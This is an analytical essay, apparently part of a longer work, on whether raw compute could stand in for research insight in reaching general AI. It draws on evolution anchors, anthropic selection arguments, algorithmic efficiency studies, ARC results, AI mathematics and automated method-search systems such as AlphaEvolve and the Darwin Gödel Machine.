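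Ahuja and Schmidt tried to settle the matter by looking for the simplest world that might still produce intelligence, but gave up. They noticed that the evolution anchor is attractive because evolution really did produce intelligence, and there is no such precedent for an artificial world that takes little compute to simulate.

### What to search through

An evolutionary algorithm can find only designs within the set its programmer has defined. If the programmer lets it vary only the number of neurons in each layer of a network, it will find a good number for each layer. In *A review of the bio anchors report*, Lin (2022) argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of designs that both contains a general intelligence and can be searched efficiently by a computer.

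Ahuja and Schmidt quote Lin's reasons for thinking that evolution searched a much larger set of candidates than AI researchers do. The brain's wiring seems far more complicated than that of the neural networks of 2020, with signals running backwards as well as forwards. The rule by which its state changes also seems more complicated. A brain can rewire itself during life, whereas a programmer usually fixes the layout of an artificial network at the start. Lin adds that the candidates need something like bodies, with senses and limbs, to connect them to their world.

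The difficulty is directly related to the arithmetic of program search. A programmer who defines the set too narrowly may leave out every intelligent design, in which case no amount of compute will help, while one who allows everything must again search the list of all programs. Evolution's way of encoding bodies and brains in DNA happened to avoid both problems, but it took a very long time to develop, and the evolution anchor excludes all the work done before the first neuron.

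Computer scientists face a milder form of this problem in everyday work. Thomas, Parnichkun and colleagues attribute the disappointing results of automated network design largely to slow progress in designing the search space. *What Does the Study of Evolutionary Algorithms Contribute to the Design Debate?* argues that such algorithms succeed only under strict conditions and with careful tuning.

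Lin gave no figure for the extra compute. A commenter thought the disagreement was a matter of intuition, with Lin seeming to put the chance that some essential design was out of reach at about 50%, Cotra at 10%, and the commenter at no more than 5%. The commenter cited the progress of AI, which is a fair reason to think that a mind need not be wired like a brain. It is a weaker reason to think that evolution would produce a mind unaided, since people designed the networks behind that progress.

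### Whether evolution was lucky

So far the estimates have assumed that one run of evolution would be enough. The fact that evolution produced human-level intelligence on Earth doesn't show that it would usually do so given a few billion years. People could only have found themselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, even if that happened on just one planet in a trillion. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were almost impossible to evolve, people would not expect to find bats and dolphins using it, so its existence is evidence that it isn't so hard to evolve.

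Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with two imaginary universes. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence, while in the other only one in 10^1000 does. In both universes, every civilisation finds that evolution produced intelligence on its own planet. A state in the second universe could pay for a complete re-run of evolution without getting human-level intelligence.

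Whether human existence favours the first universe depends on an unsettled question in probability. Suppose God tosses a fair coin, creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, and puts each in a numbered room. You are one of them, and you learn that your room is among the first ten. How likely is heads?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of some group of observers, here everyone God created. All of them are in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% are after tails. Your room number is therefore a hundred times as likely after heads, and the probability of heads is 100/101, or about 99%.

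The self-indication assumption (SIA) adds that your existence is evidence that there are many observers. Before you learn your room number, tails is a hundred times as likely as heads, because it produces a hundred times as many people. Learning the number then raises the odds of heads by the same factor, so the probability of heads is 50%.

Applied to evolution, SIA makes it very unlikely that intelligence arose through extreme luck. The universe in which intelligence evolves easily contains 10^1000 times as many planets with observers, so it gets 10^1000 times the weight. Shulman and Bostrom note that a believer in SIA would still bet heavily against the hard universe even if other evidence made it a trillion trillion times more likely. SIA does not favour the easiest evolution imaginable, because observers would then tend to appear early, whereas humans appeared after 4.5 billion years.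 It allows intelligence to be some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. Many philosophers will feel that this is too much to learn about biology by reasoning alone. The same reasoning makes it certain that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, provided this had any chance of being true to begin with.

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), if the reference class is all evolved civilisations, the existence of humans is not evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve. Useful evidence must then come from developments that were not necessary for humans to exist. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm with an extremely primitive nervous system that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses have since evolved memory and tool use independently, and crows and elephants also became clever on separate branches. It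 is hard to see why a selection effect would produce clever octopuses, so evolving an octopus or a crow from an animal with a simple nervous system is probably not very difficult.

However, this evidence does not establish how easily human-level intelligence evolves. Neurons evolved only once, and the worm may have had some rare feature that made all its descendants easy to improve. Human-level intelligence also evolved only once, although the first species to reach it may have prevented others from doing so. Octopus brains might be like chess programs, impressive within their limits but impossible to develop into anything more general.

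More evidence comes from timing. Shulman and Bostrom use an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have one hour to pick a series of locks by trial and error, and only the successes are reported. An easy lock takes about a minute. Among the successes, a lock that would normally take a hundred hours takes about as long as one that would normally take ten, because anyone who spent longer on it ran out of time. If the steps towards intelligence were like hard locks, the chance of completing n of them in a fraction f of the available time would be f^n times the chance of completing them in the full time.

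Humans appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through the Earth's habitable period, with about 1.1 billion years left. If evolving intelligence took seven hard steps, about 21% (0.8^7) of the planets where it evolved would have got there this early. With twenty steps, only about 1% would have. There were therefore probably no more than seven, and Shulman thinks it unlikely that more than one has come since the first primates. The timing doesn't show how hard each step was, and a single step could have odds of one in a trillion.

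Erdil tried to estimate how much compute this would add, and Ahuja and Schmidt report the answer as at most six orders of magnitude, which would bring the evolution anchor to 10^47 FLOP. The increase is this small because lengthening one run raises the chance of success more than adding separate runs does. In one of Hanson's models, there are six hard steps and only one planet in 10^20 produces a civilisation that spreads through space. The chance of passing six hard steps grows with the sixth power of the time available, so a single run about 2,000 times as long could replace simulations of 10^20 planets. Erdil also saw a case for no increase if everything that matters for general intelligence appeared within the last ten million years, because the steps would then have come too close together to be hard ones.

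Selection effects thus weaken the argument from evolution but do not refute it. They hardly matter under the self-indication assumption (SIA), but under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), evolution may have needed a good deal of luck, most plausibly at or before the first nervous systems. A need for luck at that stage may be the least worrying for an engineer, since computers already have parts that send signals to each other.

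### Anchors as forecasts

The most persistent critic of biological estimates is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 1990s. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky, 2021) presents a series of imaginary conversations, beginning with Moravec's 1988 projection that strong AI would arrive around 2010. Yudkowsky argues that AI advances through new methods that use computation in new ways, so the amount of computation biology used doesn't help predict when strong AI will arrive. Ahuja and Schmidt paraphrase the point by saying that no amount of hardware would have turned Eliza, a simple chat program from the 1960s, into GPT-3.

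Some of Yudkowsky's readers replied that good methods tend to appear soon after the hardware that makes them useful, which would make hardware a reasonable basis for forecasts. According to Alexander's essay on the dispute, Yudkowsky loosely estimated that training would need an amount of compute between that used in a human childhood and that used in all of evolution, and that better methods would move it towards the childhood figure. On Cotra's numbers, that range is 10^24 to 10^41 FLOP.

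Yudkowsky's criticism implies that someone will probably find a method that needs less computation first, not that 10^41 FLOP would be too little. That counts against a state programme to re-run evolution much more than against AGI, because the state would be paying for the most expensive method available while its rivals looked for a better one.

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, defends the estimates while conceding much of this. He did not expect anyone to build transformative AI by blind trial and error, and thought it could come much sooner or later than the calculations suggest. But on Cotra's projections, performing as many computations as all the animals in history would be affordable by 2100, and researchers would have had eighty years to deal with the other obstacles. He thought it would be surprising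 if they still had not succeeded. He put the probability of transformative AI at at least 10% by 2036, 50% by 2060 and about two in three by 2100.

The projection for 2100 depends on much cheaper computing, better algorithms and a much richer world. At Cotra's prices, a dollar bought 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so 10^41 FLOP would have cost 10^24 dollars, about ten billion years of the world's economic output. If the price halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the cost in 2100 would still be over $200 trillion. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* notes that with the evolution anchor alone, Cotra's model does not reach a 50% chance until about 2090, and then stays near 50%.

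The bound also holds only if 10^41 FLOP would be enough. Matching evolution's compute does not guarantee success if the programmers cannot define a suitable set of designs, or if Earth was unusually lucky. Karnofsky acknowledges a version of this worry, that it may be prohibitively difficult to set up trial and error that gives an AI enough attempts at the tasks that matter.

Cotra's overall forecast gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10%. It put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that most of its assumptions have held up well but that its dates were about twenty years too late. Cotra's estimates of spending and the price of compute were close. The large error was in algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the expected 30% more efficient. The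 compute used for the largest training runs also grew 3.6-fold a year, so effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, while Cotra had expected 3.6-fold. Putting the measured growth rates into a later version of the model, which John Crox had already examined, moves AGI to 2030. Alexander also finds that Yudkowsky was right to expect AI sooner, but that no new paradigm of the sort Yudkowsky had in mind has yet appeared.

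Some of the success may have been luck. In a comment that Alexander passes on in *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph observes that Cotra judged how AI compares with the brain partly by comparing other artificial devices with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Those comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, whatever the state of AI.

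The evolution anchor had little effect on the forecast. Alexander reports that the forecast barely changes if every anchor is removed except a brain-sized network that learns tasks lasting hours or days. If effective compute kept growing 10.7-fold a year, the crash programme's shortfall, a factor of 5 × 10^11, would disappear in about eleven years instead of nineteen. But the algorithmic gains came from training neural networks that people had designed, and there is no particular reason to expect the same gains in a simulation of worms.

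## Scaling up known methods: search or insight?

Nearly all recent progress in AI has come from training neural networks, and training is also a search. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its parameters, and a language model has billions of them. Each possible setting of the parameters is a candidate program, and training searches for one that performs well.

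The evaluator for a language model is simple. The computer runs the network on a passage of text, and the network assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The lower the probability it gave to the actual next token, the larger the error, or loss. Program search and simulated evolution both lacked a quick test for intelligence. Language-model training avoids this problem by testing a much narrower skill, next-token prediction, for which any text supplies the right answers. Networks that predict text well have turned out to be good at many other tasks too.

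Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the network on a batch of text and calculate the loss.
2. Work out, for every parameter, how much a small increase would raise or lower the loss. The full list of these slopes is the gradient.
3. Change every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, so that a parameter w becomes w − η × (its slope), where η sets the size of the step.

Calculating the slopes one at a time would require running a network with a billion parameters a billion times. Backpropagation, an algorithm based on the chain rule of calculus, works backwards from the loss and finds all of them with about as much computation as two extra runs. Training therefore takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to run the network and four to find the slopes.

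Suppose the computer instead changed all billion parameters at random, by the same total amount. Nearly every random change is almost at right angles to the best one, so for small steps it typically affects the loss about 1/32,000 as much as following the gradient would (one divided by the square root of the number of parameters). Half the time it makes the loss worse. The best of a million random changes would achieve about 1/6,500 of the gradient's improvement, and finding it would take a million runs of the network, while computing the gradient takes the equivalent of three.

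Because each step is so well aimed, training tries very few candidates. If a network with 5.8 billion parameters learns from 373 billion tokens, and the computer adjusts the parameters after every million, it tries about 373,000 settings. EFF's DES machine tried that many keys in about four millionths of a second. Each setting takes about 3.5 × 10^16 FLOP, for a total of 1.3 × 10^22. Training takes a lot of computation because each trial does, so it is not brute force in the sense of relying on the number of candidates. The limit that *The program is still there* proves for searches that use only scores doesn't apply to training either, since the gradient gives separate information about every parameter.

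The gradient is useful only where small changes to a candidate have small effects, which is true of a network's parameters but not of the bits in an ordinary program. People also still choose the network's design, the text and the test. The strength of the brute-force argument's first premise depends on how much those choices have contributed compared with compute.

### The Bitter Lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation" are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then stalled, and programs that relied on large-scale search or learning overtook theirs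 as computers became cheaper.

Sutton's essay supports the idea that compute can replace knowledge of the subject matter, though people often take it to mean that compute can replace insight of every kind. A language model needs no rules of grammar from a linguist, and nobody has to understand how the finished network works, which is a good part of what the first premise claims. But somebody still has to find methods that keep improving with more compute, as Sutton advised researchers to do.

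The advice also doesn't help anyone choose between two equally general methods. Before 2017 the usual design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which reads a text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. That year researchers at Google introduced the transformer, which lets each token draw directly on all the earlier ones. Neither has grammar rules built in, and both learn by gradient descent. If compute were all that mattered, a developer could scale up either and get much the same result.

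According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026. On that account, scaling worked because the previous eight years of research had produced methods worth scaling.

### What made training more efficient

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods reduced the compute needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of about 22,000, according to a 2024 estimate led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They first trained a small transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much more compute the network needed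 to reach the same loss. Most of the newer components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying all the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, gave a factor of 21.7, but the changes combined reduced compute by a factor of only 7.9.

They then trained LSTMs, early transformers and modern transformers in a range of sizes, from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. These networks are tiny by current standards, and the final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors. For each design, the loss closely followed the formula

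loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

where C is the training compute, 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no model could avoid, and A and α depend on the design. α was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. These differences look small. But to halve the avoidable part of the loss, a developer needs 2^(1/α) times as much compute, which is about 31,000 times as much with an LSTM and 1,700 times as much with a modern transformer. The numbers also depend on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, put the factor at roughly 90 for transformers, using results from larger experiments at DeepMind. Even at that rate, a thousandfold increase in compute reduces the error only to about a third.

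The transformer is a scale-dependent innovation, meaning that its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to match a transformer that used about 10^15 FLOP, and 29 times as much to match one that used about 3 × 10^16. On the fitted curves, the ratio increases about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. By contrast, the advantage of modern transformers over early ones hardly changed with scale.

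Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent innovation, which corrected an earlier mistake. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must choose between a larger network and more text. In 2020 a team at OpenAI led by Jared Kaplan recommended putting most of any extra compute into size. DeepMind's Chinchilla study found in 2022 that size and text should grow in about equal proportion. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical amount for a notable model in 2023, Kaplan's rule gives a network of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The Chinchilla rule gives the network in the earlier example, with 5.8 billion parameters and 373 billion tokens. A developer following the Chinchilla rule could match the performance of Kaplan's network with 3.7 times less compute, and the difference is greater at larger scales.

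Extending the curves to 2023 compute levels gives a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The separate factors multiply, so the table gives their shares on a logarithmic scale, where they add up.

| Change | Reduction in compute | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Better balance of size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6-fold | 12% |

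The two scale-dependent changes thus account for 88% of the gain. This estimate extrapolates across some five orders of magnitude and is sensitive to the exponents. If the gap between the exponents of the LSTM and the transformer were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860, although the two changes would still account for most of it. It is also unclear how many developers followed Kaplan's rule, and the study covers only the initial training on text. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the scores of 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability and found somewhat faster gains in efficiency than earlier estimates had.

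If the result is even roughly right, insight and compute each make the other more valuable. A developer with 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold from all these methods, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law, the steady doubling of what a chip can hold, would bring in ten years. For a developer with a very large computer, the same methods are equivalent to having thousands of times as much compute.

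The fitted curves also give a rough estimate of what a state would get from compute alone. Suppose that the crash programme with 2 × 10^29 FLOP trained one enormous LSTM because nobody in it knew of the transformer. The LSTM would reach the same loss as a transformer trained with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the usual outside estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Without the transformer, the state would therefore need about 37,000 times as much compute for the same result. Changing the gap between the exponents by a quarter moves this figure about ninefold in either direction, and the calculation extrapolates the curves much further than Gundlach and colleagues did. It also assumes that a computer could train an LSTM of that size.

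That last assumption is doubtful. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, argue that the main achievement of research on network design since 2019 has been to make more compute usable. As networks grow, memory runs out and gradients can explode or shrink to nothing, and much research has gone into preventing this. Gundlach and colleagues point to another way ideas depend on compute. An innovation whose benefit depends on scale may look unremarkable or even harmful in a small test, so researchers without a large computer may never notice it. A rich state would have an advantage here if its researchers had such ideas to test.

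Better training text is the other large contribution. Patel and Han trained a model for every combination of seven network designs and seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and better designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. This doesn't contradict Gundlach and colleagues, because Patel and Han's study begins after the invention of the transformer and Gundlach and colleagues didn't test different texts. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection came from a much larger part of the web, and its makers used a classifier to select the text most likely to improve a model.

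Some of this progress does look like brute force. Patel and Han relay the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's observation that automated researchers could find such improvements simply by training models on different texts and comparing the results. But they caution that selecting text carefully probably matters less for large networks, which have the capacity to take in worse text as well.

### The falling price of a given score

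Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that developers with small computers gain little from new methods. Yet the price of a given level of performance has been falling fast for everyone. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date, on five tests covering mathematics, science and games of skill. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could do so for 0.04 cents. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025), found five- to tenfold decreases a year.

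These are the costs of running a finished model, whereas *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* deals with the cost of training one. A developer can reduce running costs by spending more on training. Patel and Han note that leading developers train their networks on up to 100 times as much text as the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller network with more training is cheaper to run. Developers can also train small models on the answers of large ones. Meanwhile, the cost of training the most advanced language models has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI research cited in Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*.

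Repeating an existing result has therefore become much cheaper, while achieving a new one has become more expensive. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall fastest just after a score is first reached, by 66% a quarter, and half as fast two years later. They suggest that developers can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. These figures don't give a price for a capability that nobody has reached, so a government that divided the estimated cost of AGI by thirteen every year would be assuming that somebody else had already built it.

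A state that paid to be first might or might not keep its lead, depending on what it wanted the AI for. Fogelson and colleagues prove that on any measure with a maximum, such as a test marked out of 100, developers with fixed budgets eventually catch up with those whose spending keeps growing, as long as both benefit from better hardware and methods. On some measures without a maximum, such as the length of the tasks an AI can complete reliably, the lead persists. Having a thousand times as much compute would eventually make little difference to a state that wanted accurate translations, but it could keep helping a state in a contest against another state's AI.

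### The ARC puzzles

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce any level of skill with enough practice data or built-in knowledge. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill. By this definition, a program that needs millions of games to play chess well is less intelligent than a child who plays decently after fifty.

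To measure this, Chollet devised a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on old puzzles is of limited use.

Brute force at first did better than language models on the ARC puzzles. The winner of a public contest in 2020 wrote 142 operations on grids and had a computer try short combinations until one reproduced the examples. There are about 400 million ways to choose four such operations in a row. The program solved about 21% of the hidden puzzles, though it relied on a person's judgement of which operations would be useful. Chollet's team later found that, together, the contest entries had solved 49%, all through some form of brute-force program search. The team regarded this as a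 flaw in the test and designed ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, to resist such search.

Greenblatt replaced the hand-written operations with a language model in 2024. GPT-4o wrote about 8,000 programs for each puzzle, and the computer kept those that reproduced the examples. This solved 50% of a public set of puzzles. The method was still generate-and-test, but the hints came from training on human text.

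Scores on the newer tests have since risen very quickly. Chollet and colleagues (2025) report in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3% on that test in May 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to results from ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, quoted by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Astra also scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games in which players get no instructions and must discover the goal by acting. When ARC Prize launched the games in March 2026, people could solve all of them and the leading models scored under 1%.

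Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so blind trial and error is a poor strategy. Astra's perfect score therefore means that it learned new games efficiently, which is a large part of what Chollet asked for. It had some help from engineers, who had adapted the test setup to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, Astra scored 70.3%.

Astra's efficiency looks less impressive if its training counts as experience. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that developers have made much progress in getting models to learn from less data, and thinks they have mostly supplied wider and better data. A person learns to talk from a tiny fraction of the words that a language model needs. Needing so much data might not be much of a drawback for a state, which would pay for the training once and could then use the model as often as it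 liked, but it would be a serious one in a field where the necessary data do not exist.

### Whether trained systems only search

A model built by an enormous search might also solve problems only by searching. Mathematics provides some evidence on this, because one can often estimate how large a blind search would have to be.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude Fable to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture concerns functions that use polynomials to move the points of a space. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* explains that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the function does not fold or flatten the space around any point. *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026) gives the conjecture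 as the claim that whenever the determinant has such a constant value, another polynomial function can reverse the first.

A function that has such a determinant but sends two different points to the same point disproves the conjecture. It is easy to find functions with either property, but for decades nobody found one with both. Alpöge's example works in three dimensions, and the two-dimensional case remains open. Checking the example was quick. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) verified it with proof-checking software in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, which is dated the same day as the announcement.

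Mathematicians disagreed about how much the discovery revealed. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes Andrew Blumberg, who called the result exactly the kind of thing to expect from AI, since checking the great many polynomials is hard for people but not for machines. *Brute intelligence* quotes Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, who thought the example was "highly unlikely to be located by brute force".

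A rough count supports Tao. A function in three dimensions whose polynomials have degree four or less is made up of three polynomials with 35 coefficients each, or 105 in all. Even if every coefficient is limited to −1, 0 or 1, there are 3^105, or about 10^50, such functions, too many for the crash programme to get through at one step each. A competent searcher would use symmetry and algebra to rule out most of them, but that already requires insight. Tao's remark rules out a search through the possibilities in order, but Fable may still have tried and rejected many candidates, as mathematicians do, with a good idea of which were promising.

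OpenAI's October 2026 release is evidence that a trained model may need little searching. *New Math from OpenAI* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, and obtained 372 groups of results. The average solution took as much computing power as three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). At a hundred tokens a second, three hours is about a million tokens, or the length of several long novels. The same model had needed 88 hours for the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The choice of problems involved some trial and error, as nine out of ten attempts did not lead to a published result.

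If AI systems mainly searched, one would expect them to do best at counterexamples, where a single success settles the question and a computer can often check each candidate. The LessWrong author djbinder (2026) tested this in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, using open problems ranked by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

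This evidence is indirect, because a computer can also search for proofs, using proof-checking software to test each attempt. But blind search is even less promising for proofs than for polynomials. Hutter's algorithm could not reach even a two-line proof, and many of OpenAI's papers are over 100 pages long. A model that produces such proofs within hours must have learned a great deal about where to look. It learned this through a search that took a lot of computation, but the search relied on a method people had invented and text people had written.

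## Using machines to search for better methods

A state with plenty of hardware and few good researchers might try to use its computers to invent training methods as well as to run them. The search would test many methods and score each by how well a system performs after being trained with it. If this worked on a large scale, computing power would make up for the programme's lack of insight.

### AutoML-Zero

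Real, Liang and colleagues (*AutoML-Zero*, 2020) tried this at Google with as little human help as they could manage. They built candidate programs from 65 basic operations typically learned by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers, taking a sine or multiplying a matrix by a vector. They left out calculus, so a program could learn by following a gradient only if the gradient calculation also evolved.

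Each program had three parts: Setup prepared the memory, Predict gave an answer, and Learn changed the memory after seeing the right answer. The main task was to tell two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. The computer ran Predict and Learn on each training picture in turn, then ran Predict alone on new pictures and recorded the error. The search began with a population of about 100 empty programs on each processor core and repeated four steps:

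1. Delete the oldest program.
2. Draw ten programs at random and copy the one with the best score.
3. Nine times out of ten, change the copy at random, by adding or removing an instruction, rewriting one of the three parts, or altering a detail such as which number an instruction reads.
4. Score the copy and add it to the population.

Random guessing would rarely have found a good program, even for fitting a straight line to data. Real and colleagues had fixed the program's length and removed every unnecessary operation, yet only one random program in 10^7 did better than the standard method. On other simple tasks, good programs were as rare as one in 10^12. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient as guessing on the straight-line task. On curved data, it produced a two-layer neural network, while guessing found nothing.

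The search's results also depended on the test. With only one task to solve, evolution produced a program with the correct parameters written into it, but with a hundred different tasks it produced backpropagation, which could find the parameters for each. In both cases Real and colleagues had allowed only the operations that such a network needs.

They then lifted that restriction and ran the search on 10,000 cores for five days, equivalent to about 137 years on a single core. To save time, they shrank each picture from 3,072 numbers to between 8 and 256. At the quoted speed of 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second per core, such a search could test about 10^13 programs. The best evolved algorithm classified 84.06% of full-size pictures correctly, compared with 82.22% for a hand-designed two-layer network. The search had rediscovered several known techniques, including one similar to averaging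 a network's parameters over the course of training.

This is evidence that search can find a learning algorithm without built-in knowledge of how learning works. But the algorithm it found performed only slightly better than a very simple network, and the programs could not express some techniques that good image networks already used. For example, they had no loops, so evolution had to discover each layer of a network separately.

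More hardware helped in a simplified version of the experiment, where 53% of runs on 1,000 cores beat a plain neural network, compared with 10% on 100 cores and none on 10. These runs included four human-designed refinements to the search, such as recognising programs that behaved exactly like earlier ones. Without the refinements, no run succeeded even on 1,000 cores, so they helped more than a tenfold increase in hardware.

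### AlphaEvolve

Nearly all random changes to a program are useless or harmful. AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, asks a language model for changes instead. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change and writes the evaluator. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, illustrate the cycle with a network that classifies images:

1. The computer picks a parent program from a database, along with some earlier programs for inspiration. The parent here is a network with three blocks of layers, which classifies 86.2% of the images correctly.
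2. It puts their code and scores into a prompt and asks the language model for an improvement.
3. The model writes specific edits. In the example it doubles the number of blocks to six and changes the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's parameters, to one that also keeps them small.
4. The computer applies the edits, trains the new network and measures its accuracy. To save compute, it can start with easy tests and reserve the harder ones for programs that pass.
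5. The new program goes into the database with its score. Good programs are likely to become parents in later rounds, but the database also keeps some variety, since the best program may be a dead end.

A model trained on a great deal of code and research suggests changes that are far better than random ones. FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system, used small language models and needed millions of proposals, while AlphaEvolve needs only thousands. In the earlier formula for the compute a search needs, N × c, a smaller N leaves room for a larger c, and AlphaEvolve can use around 100 compute-hours to test one candidate. It did worse when Novikov and colleagues used only a small model, or when they gave the model the same starting program every time instead of letting it build on earlier results.

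AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a faster way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers, using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it in this setting for 56 years. AlphaEvolve also improved on the best known methods for 13 other matrix sizes. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, it matched the best known construction about 75% of the time and beat it about 20% of the time.

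Google also used AlphaEvolve to improve its own computing systems. It found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. It also made an important matrix-multiplication routine 23% faster, which shortened the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on, by 1%. These two figures imply that the routine took up only about 5% of the training time. Finding the faster routine took days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

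Even a 1% gain is worth a lot of money to Google, but training methods have been getting roughly three times as efficient every year, or about 1% every three days. AlphaEvolve would have to produce such gains steadily, or find some much larger ones, to replace the researchers behind that trend.

AlphaEvolve also relied on experts to set the problems. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the open problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to present the problems to it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, describes specialists spending many months finding out which constraints and scoring rules would lead it to valid solutions.

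The software is easier to obtain. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems and works well with models whose weights anyone can download. *MLEvolve* (2026), by Du, Yan and colleagues at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a system that outperformed AlphaEvolve on mathematical optimisation tasks and won medals in 65.3% of the machine-learning competitions in a standard benchmark, with 12 hours for each. A state programme could therefore copy the method, but it would still need people who knew which problems to give it.

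### Improving the improver

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, proposed in 2003, is a program that rewrites any part of itself as soon as it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for a modern AI system, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) replaces the proof with a test.

The system starts with one coding agent, a language model inside a program that gives it instructions and tools. The agent reads the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The new agent then takes a set of coding tests, starting with ten tasks that check whether it still works. If it can still edit code, it joins an archive from which the system picks the next parent. The system is most likely to pick high scorers, especially those with few offspring, but it may pick even a poor agent, because its features might prove useful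 later.

Zhang and colleagues reasoned that an agent that got better at coding would also get better at editing itself. Over 80 rounds of self-editing, the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a test of real problems in existing software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another test, Polyglot. Progress was slower when the original agent made all the changes, which supports their reasoning.

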